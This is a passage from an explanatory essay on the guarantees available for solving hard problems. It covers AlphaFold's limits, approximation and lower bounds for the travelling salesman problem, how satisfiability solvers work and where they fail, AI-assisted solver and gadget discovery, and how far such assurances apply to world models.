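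AlphaFold fails especially clearly on proteins that switch between two folds. One such protein, KaiB, is part of the daily clock of some bacteria and rearranges a large part of its structure as the clock runs. Devlina Chakravarty and Lauren Porter found in 2022 that AlphaFold 2 typically predicted one of the two shapes of such proteins and missed the other, often with moderate or high confidence. In a larger 2024 study, their group generated more than 280,000 predictions with several versions of AlphaFold 2 and 3. They found both shapes for only 35% of the fold-switching proteins that were probably in the training data. For proteins outside the training data, a similar number of predictions captured only one of seven switches. The confidence scores tended to favor other predictions over the correct alternative shapes, so users couldn't rely on the scores to identify those shapes.

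Some of the successes in this study came from memorising training examples, and predictions of how drugs bind to proteins show a similar weakness. In 2025, Peter Škrinjar and colleagues tested AlphaFold 3 and similar programs on drug-like molecules bound to proteins, using structures published after the programs' training data ended. Accuracy fell sharply as the test cases became less similar to the training data. In February 2026, Isomorphic Labs, a sister company of DeepMind, said that its newer system more than doubled AlphaFold 3's accuracy on the hardest of these cases, but this is the company's own figure.

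In another 2025 study, Matthew Masters and colleagues replaced the amino acids that hold a molecule in a protein with ones that couldn't hold it, or that filled the space where it had been. AlphaFold 3 and its competitors often still put the molecule in its old position, sometimes overlapping with the protein's atoms. An ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed this, because it uses unaltered proteins, which resemble the training data. People who design new proteins or drugs work with this kind of altered case, so they have to check the predictions with a physical simulation or an experiment.

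## Solving large routing and satisfiability problems

AlphaFold's users have no proved limit on the error in a particular structure. People who plan routes or solve logical puzzles often do have such a limit, because theorists have studied the travelling salesman problem and satisfiability more closely than almost any other NP-hard problems. Their work provides three kinds of assurance:

- An approximation ratio limits how far an algorithm's answer can be from the best one, on every possible input.
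- A per-instance bound limits this distance for one input, once somebody has calculated the bound for that input.
- A good record shows that a method has done better than its competitors so far. It doesn't limit the distance at all.

### Tours with a guaranteed ratio

The travelling salesman problem is to find the shortest round trip that visits every stop on a list once, given the distance between each pair of stops.

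If the distances can be arbitrary numbers, no polynomial-time algorithm has any finite approximation ratio unless P = NP. Suppose 100 guests are to sit at a round table, and each will sit only between two friends. Deciding whether such a seating exists is NP-complete. Suppose also that the host has a fast routing algorithm that never returns a trip more than 1,000 times as long as the shortest. The host treats the guests as stops, and sets the distance between two guests to 1 if they are friends and 100,001 if they aren't. If a good seating exists, the shortest trip is 100 long, so the algorithm must return a trip no longer than 100,000. That trip can't include a pair of strangers, so it is a good seating. If no good seating exists, every trip is longer than 100,000. The algorithm would therefore solve the seating problem. The same argument works for any larger ratio if the host sets a larger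 distance between strangers.

Real distances don't behave like this. Two strangers with a common friend would be 100,001 apart, but only 2 apart by way of the friend. Distances are called metric if going through a third stop is never shorter than going directly. For metric distances, Nicos Christofides found an algorithm in 1976 with a ratio of 3/2, and Anatoly Serdyukov found it independently. Take a depot with four villages, each 1 km away, to the north, east, south and west:

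1. Connect all the stops with the shortest possible network, which never contains a loop. Here it consists of the four roads from the depot, 4 km in total.
2. Find the stops with an odd number of links. These are the four villages, which have one link each.
3. Pair up the odd stops so that the distances within the pairs add up to as little as possible, and add a link for each pair. Linking north to east and south to west adds 2.83 km.
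4. Every stop now has an even number of links, so a van can drive along each link exactly once and end where it started. It goes from the depot to north, east, the depot, south, west and back to the depot.
5. Skip any stop the van has already visited. It now drives directly from east to south, and the trip is 6.24 km long.

The network in step 1 is no longer than the shortest round trip, because removing one link from that trip leaves a network that still connects all the stops. The links added in step 3 total at most half the length of the shortest round trip. This can be shown with a van that follows the shortest trip but stops only at the odd stops. The number of odd stops is always even, so every other link of the van's route pairs them up, and the remaining links pair them up another way. The shorter of these two pairings is at most half the trip. The total is therefore at most 3/2 of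 the shortest trip, and skipping stops never increases it.

Nobody had improved on this ratio when the lecture notes *Limits of Approximation Algorithms* (2010) appeared. Anna Karlin, Nathan Klein and Shayan Oveis Gharan did so in *A (Slightly) Improved Approximation Algorithm for Metric TSP* (2020), published at a conference in 2021. Their algorithm replaces the shortest network in step 1 with a randomly chosen one, which on average shortens the connections needed to pair up the odd stops. They proved that this lowers the ratio by slightly more than 10⁻³⁶. On a tour of 7.5 million kilometres, that is a few trillionths of the width of a proton. The algorithm may perform much better than they proved, since they knew of no example in which its expected ratio exceeds 4/3.

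Special kinds of distance allow better guarantees. If the distance between two stops is the number of links between them in a network, the best ratio was 7/5 for 14 years, until Gupta, Sohrabi and Tuncel lowered it to 89/64, or about 1.39, in *Approximating graphic TSP by b-matchings* (2026). For points on a flat map, Sanjeev Arora and Joseph Mitchell independently showed in the 1990s that polynomial-time algorithms can come within any fixed percentage of the shortest tour. Arora's method cuts the map into smaller and smaller squares and lets the tour cross each boundary only at certain gates, so it can combine the best routes through small squares into routes through larger ones. More gates make the detours shorter but the computation slower. The guarantee depends on the map having few dimensions. According to the survey *Inapproximability of Combinatorial Optimization Problems*, no such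 algorithms exist if the number of dimensions grows as the logarithm of the number of stops, unless P = NP.

### Why seven eighths is the limit

When each 3-SAT condition mentions three different guests, the host who decides for one guest at a time always meets at least seven eighths of the conditions, since deciding by coin flip would break one in eight on average. In 1997 Johan Håstad proved that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a larger fixed share unless P = NP, even when all the conditions can hold at once.

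His proof builds on the PCP (probabilistically checkable proofs) theorem. Anyone with a solution to an NP problem can write it in a format that lets a checker tell whether it is probably right by reading only a few randomly chosen bits. Håstad found a format in which the checker reads three bits and tests only whether their sum is odd or even. Some string of bits passes nearly every test if the problem has a solution, but otherwise no string passes much more than half. Each test is an odd-or-even equation, so it is NP-hard to tell whether nearly all the equations in a list can hold at once or only slightly more than half.

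Each equation translates into four conditions. For example, "an odd number of Ana, Ben and Carla come" becomes:

- Ana comes, or Ben comes, or Carla comes.
- Ana comes, or Ben stays home, or Carla stays home.
- Ana stays home, or Ben comes, or Carla stays home.
- Ana stays home, or Ben stays home, or Carla comes.

All four conditions hold if the equation does, and exactly one fails if it doesn't. So when nearly all the equations can hold, nearly all the conditions can too. When only about half the equations can hold, one condition fails in at least about half of the groups of four, so at most about 1 − 1/2 × 1/4 = 7/8 of the conditions hold. An algorithm that guaranteed 88% would distinguish the two cases. Håstad needed a more elaborate format for lists in which every condition can hold.

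This argument depends on a few equations having to fail. If all the equations could hold at once, Gaussian elimination would quickly find a solution, as it does for parities without errors.

Theorists prove limits for the travelling salesman problem by translating the same equations into road maps, with a small piece of network, called a gadget, for each equation. In 1999 they used this method to show that no polynomial-time algorithm for metric distances can guarantee a ratio below 5381/5380 unless P = NP. Better gadgets raised the limit in several steps to 117/116, and *Reinforced Generation of Combinatorial Structures* (Nagda, Raghavan and Thakurta, 2025) raised it to 111/110. The best possible guarantee for metric distances therefore lies between 0.9% and almost 50% above the shortest tour. Many theorists suspect that a ratio of 4/3 is achievable.

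### Certifying one tour

The van's trip between the depot and the villages was 6.24 km long. Christofides' guarantee doesn't rule out a trip of 4.2 km, but for this map we can easily prove that none exists. Suppose we draw a circle with a radius of 0.707 km around each of the four villages and one with a radius of 0.293 km around the depot. Every round trip has to reach the centre of each circle and leave again, so it travels at least twice the radius inside each circle. Because the circles don't overlap, we can add these distances, and every round trip is at least 2 × (4 × 0.707 + 0.293) = 6.24 km long. No trip is therefore shorter than the van's.

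Circles alone give a weak bound when stops form clusters, so one also draws moats around groups of stops, since every tour has to cross a moat at least twice. Linear programming can find the best bound of this kind, called the Held–Karp bound. The linear program lets the van use a fraction of a link, such as a half or a tenth, as long as the fractions at every stop add up to two and those on the links leaving any group of stops add up to at least two. Valenzuela and Jones, in *Estimating the Held-Karp lower bound for the geometric TSP*, recommend this bound for judging tours when nobody knows the shortest one.

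To close the remaining gap, a program adds rules that every real tour satisfies, which raises the bound. It then splits the problem in two, for instance into tours that use a particular link and tours that don't, and calculates a bound for each part. It can discard a part once its bound exceeds the length of the best tour found so far. George Dantzig, Ray Fulkerson and Selmer Johnson solved a 49-city problem with linear programming in 1954.

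The largest instance solved so far, according to the University of Waterloo's *Optimal 85,900-Point Tour*, comes from the design of a computer chip at Bell Laboratories in the 1980s. The number of possible tours has more than 386,000 digits. Proving a tour optimal took about 136 years of processor time, spread over many machines between February 2005 and April 2006. Keld Helsgaun had already found a tour of the same length in May 2004 with his program LKH, according to the university's list of records. LKH repeatedly removes a few links from a tour, reconnects the pieces differently and keeps the change if the tour gets shorter. It has no useful approximation ratio, but in practice its tours are much closer to optimal than those of Christofides' algorithm, which are typically about 10% too long.

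A more recent computation shows how much harder it can be to prove that a tour is the shortest than to find it. The University of Waterloo's *korea81998 Computation* describes a walking tour of 81,998 bars in South Korea. Within an hour of receiving the data in December 2024, Helsgaun found a tour less than 0.1% longer than the shortest, and he found the shortest the next day. The team needed about two more months to prove that no shorter tour exists, and the whole project took about 44 years of processor time. For the proof, they split the problem into only 2,121 parts, compared with 830,505 for a smaller tour of American historic sites in 2016. They had changed their strategy, but they couldn't rule out that they were just lucky with this instance.

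A bound can show that a tour is close to optimal even when nobody can prove that it is optimal. The University of Waterloo's *World TSP* covers 1,904,711 towns and research stations. The best known tour is about 7.5 million kilometres long, and a bound from 2007 shows that no tour can be more than 3,538 km shorter. The record has improved by only 22 km since October 2011, including 44 metres in October 2025. Most of the remaining gap is therefore probably there because the bound is too low, not because the tour is too long, but nobody has proved this.

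| Instance | Stops | Largest possible excess of the best tour |
|---|---|---|
| Bell Laboratories chip | 85,900 | none |
| Bars in South Korea | 81,998 | none |
| Places around the world | 1,904,711 | 0.0471% |
| LRB744710, another chip | 744,710 | no bound listed |

The last row gives a record tour with no proof of how close it is to optimal. Contestants have improved the tour for LRB744710 several times since 2002, but the University of Waterloo's *LRB744710* lists no lower bound.

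The best known solution to a routing problem can be longer than necessary even when many people compete to improve it. In vehicle routing, a fleet of vans has to serve customers at agreed times. CVRPLib's *Updates* (2026), a log of the best known solutions, lists improvements on most days of November 2026. For a problem with about 480 stops, the total distance with seven vans fell from 28,124 to 27,847 between 4 and 25 November. The earlier solution was at least about 1% too long. The new one may also be too long, and the improvement doesn't put a limit on how much.

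For some inputs, a good certificate may be infeasible to find. Suppose everyone in a town has four friends, chosen at random, and a host wants to divide the town between two halls, separating as many pairs of friends as possible. Nagda and colleagues show how to certify quickly, for almost every such town, that no division separates more than 91.6% of the pairs. If a conjecture by Dmitriy Kunisky and Xifan Yu is correct, no fast method can certify a limit below 91.1%. But evidence suggests that the best division typically separates less than 91.1% of the pairs, so if the conjecture holds, the host could have the best division and no feasible way to prove that it is the best.

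### How satisfiability solvers work

Satisfiability solvers don't need an approximation. They try to find a guest list that meets every condition, or to prove that none exists. Most modern ones use a method that João Marques-Silva and Karem Sakallah introduced in 1996, called conflict-driven clause learning. Suppose the list includes these conditions:

- Ana stays home, or Ben comes.
- Ben stays home, or Carla stays home, or Dev comes.
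- Ben stays home, or Carla stays home, or Dev stays home.

The solver might proceed as follows:

1. It tries inviting Ana. The first condition then forces it to invite Ben.
2. It tries inviting Eve and then Finn, which forces nothing.
3. It tries inviting Carla. The second condition now requires Dev to come, and the third requires him to stay home.
4. It traces this conflict back to its causes, which are Ben and Carla, and adds a new condition to the list: Ben stays home, or Carla stays home.
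5. It returns to the point where it had invited only Ana and Ben. The new condition forces Carla to stay home.

Without the new condition, a solver could run into the same conflict again for every combination of choices about Eve and Finn. With 20 irrelevant guests in between, this could happen about a million times. Solvers also restart often and prioritize decisions about guests involved in recent conflicts.

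The method works well on formulas that come from engineering. For example, a chip designer may ask whether two versions of a circuit can ever give different outputs. Each condition describes one small component, and once the solver fixes the circuit's inputs, the conditions force all the other values. A few decisions can therefore determine the values of all the variables in a huge formula. Gwern notes that planning problems translated into this form can have millions of variables and conditions. Researchers have proposed several measures of such structure, but none reliably predicts how long a solver will take.

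A solver gives no useful guarantee about its running time, but when it finishes, anyone can check the result. If the answer is yes, the solver provides a solution that can be checked against the original conditions. If the answer is no, it can save every condition it added, and a much simpler program can verify them one by one. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used this method to prove that every way of colouring the whole numbers from 1 to 7,825 red and blue gives all three numbers in some solution of a² + b² = c² the same colour. The proof took up about 200 terabytes.

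### Small formulas that defeat them

A standard conflict-driven solver can't feasibly solve some formulas with only a few hundred variables. Suppose 21 guests each need their own chair, and there are only 20 chairs. A person sees at once that this is impossible. Written as a formula, the problem takes 420 yes-or-no variables, one for each pairing of a guest with a chair. In 1985 Armin Haken proved that the number of steps a method called resolution needs to show the impossibility grows exponentially with the number of chairs. A resolution step combines two conditions that disagree about one variable and drops that variable. In the invitation example above, combining the second and third conditions drops Dev and gives the solver's new condition. Since a standard solver derives all its conditions this way, it can't avoid Haken's limit by making better choices about whom to invite next.

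This puzzle, known as the pigeonhole problem, is easy for a program that can add inequalities. Each guest needs a chair, so the total number of seats taken must be at least 21, but 20 chairs holding at most one guest each limit that total to 20. As with parities and gradient descent, the difficulty depends on the method of reasoning.

When each condition in a formula mentions three guests chosen at random, the difficulty depends on the number of conditions per guest. With far fewer than about 4.27, nearly every formula has a solution, and one is usually easy to find, while with more, almost none has a solution. The change becomes very sudden as the number of guests grows. Formulas near this threshold are hard because they contain few clues about whether they can be satisfied. With 1,000 guests and 4,267 conditions, about half of the formulas have no valid guest list, yet the average number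 of valid lists per formula is over 10⁵³ because a few formulas have an enormous number of them.

In 1988 Vašek Chvátal and Endre Szemerédi proved that almost all random formulas above the threshold need exponentially long proofs by resolution. In practice, proving that a formula near the threshold has no solution becomes infeasible well before 1,000 variables. Finding a solution when there is one can be much easier. In 2002 Marc Mézard, Giorgio Parisi and Riccardo Zecchina introduced survey propagation, a relative of belief propagation, which can solve formulas with up to a million variables at about 4.2 conditions per variable. But failing to find a solution this way doesn't prove that none exists.

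### AI systems on NP-hard problems

AI systems can try to produce a solution directly, or they can improve the programs that search for one. Neural networks that produce tours do well on small maps. Wizwand's leaderboard *Traveling Salesman Problem on Expansion TSP100* (2026) shows that on maps with 100 stops, the best learned method's tours are only 0.16% longer than those of LKH-3, a version of Helsgaun's program. However, exact solvers need at most a few seconds for maps this size. On random maps with 10,000 stops, Wizwand's *Traveling Salesman Problem on TSP-10k* (2026) shows the best learned method's tours are 2.7% longer than LKH-3's. Another learned method's tours were nearly twice as long as LKH-3's, while those from a simple rule that adds one stop at a time were only 12% longer. Wizwand collects published results, so the conditions may differ, but the figures suggest that what a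 network learns from small maps may not help on large ones.

Tests of whether language models can solve satisfiability problems need carefully chosen formulas, because most random ones are easy. *Natural Language Satisfiability* (2025) recommends choosing test cases from the narrow band near the threshold. Outside this band, a model can score well by relying on the number of conditions instead of logical reasoning. *Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?* (2025) also uses the threshold to compare models on formulas of different difficulty.

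Language models have had more impressive results when they write the solver. *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness* (2025) introduces SATLUTION, in which language-model agents repeatedly rewrite a complete satisfiability solver and test each version. The agents started with five solvers from the 2024 SAT Competition, an annual contest, and received feedback only from that year's test problems. According to the paper, after dozens of rounds some of the new solvers outperformed the winners of the 2025 competition. This comparison tested the solvers on new problems, but it took place outside the competition. If the new solvers still rely on resolution, Haken's theorem applies to them as well.

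People using dedicated heuristics still set most of the records in vehicle routing. CVRPLib lists dozens of entries for November 2026 and describes one as AI-assisted. That entry improved six solutions by repeatedly selecting part of an existing solution and reoptimising that part.

AI systems also contribute to the theory. Nagda and colleagues found their gadgets with AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly modifies a program that generates candidates, and a separate program scores them. One gadget for the travelling salesman problem has only 12 points and 20 links, but checking it meant considering about 11!, or 40 million, constraints. For some other problems, checking a single gadget took so long that they also used AlphaEvolve to make the checking program about 10,000 times faster. They verified the final gadgets with a slow program that tries every case, so their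 theorems don't depend on the AI-written shortcuts.

In all of these successes, the computer can score a candidate exactly, by adding up a tour's length, checking a guest list or verifying a gadget. A language model can therefore make many bad suggestions without doing harm. Such a search is harder to set up for a world model, because nobody has a complete list of the questions the model should answer correctly.

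### Which assurances carry over to world models

Approximation ratios for routing problems don't carry over well to modelling people. The good ones depend on special properties of the input, such as metric distances or points on a map. Nobody has identified a comparable property of data about people, and without one, the guarantees for the length of a tokenised text, the size of an automaton or the error in a conditional probability are nearly worthless. A ratio also limits only a solution's score. This is enough for a driver choosing between two tours of almost the same length, even if they use different roads. But two models that predict a shop's records equally well can give different predictions about whether its door will open during a power cut, which matters to somebody who needs to get in.

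A per-instance bound requires a limit on how good any solution could be. Routing has one because every tour has to cross every circle, but there is no known minimum error that every model of human behaviour must have. A better model may predict some of what looks like chance today, and if models can be arbitrary programs, Chaitin's argument rules out a useful proof that one is optimal. Researchers can still calculate bounds for models of a restricted form, as with the linear program for token vocabularies, but these bounds cover only models of that form. They can also generate the data themselves, so that they know the lowest possible error, but then the bound applies only to an artificial world.

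Certificates are more useful for reasoning with a finished model. A planner that uses a map can prove that its route is the shortest one on that map, and a satisfiability solver can prove that a set of rules permits no timetable. Such proofs apply to the real world only if the model is accurate. The University of Waterloo's *Shortest-possible walking tour to 81,998 bars in South Korea* gives a total walking time of 178 days, 1 hour, 56 minutes and 17 seconds, which is optimal for the 3.4 billion walking times that a routing program calculated. If a footbridge closes, a different tour may be shorter, even though the proof still holds for the original walking times.

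That leaves records, which are the main evidence for large language models. A new record can show that an older model was far from the best, as when nncp's result on English Wikipedia showed that gzip's output was at least three times as large as necessary. But without a lower bound, records can't show how much room for improvement is left, because a record that has reached the optimum looks the same as one that is stuck. The record for the 85,900-point tour stopped improving in 2004 because the tour was already optimal. The Hutter Prize record has improved slowly under strict limits on time and memory, while larger programs have compressed the same file further.
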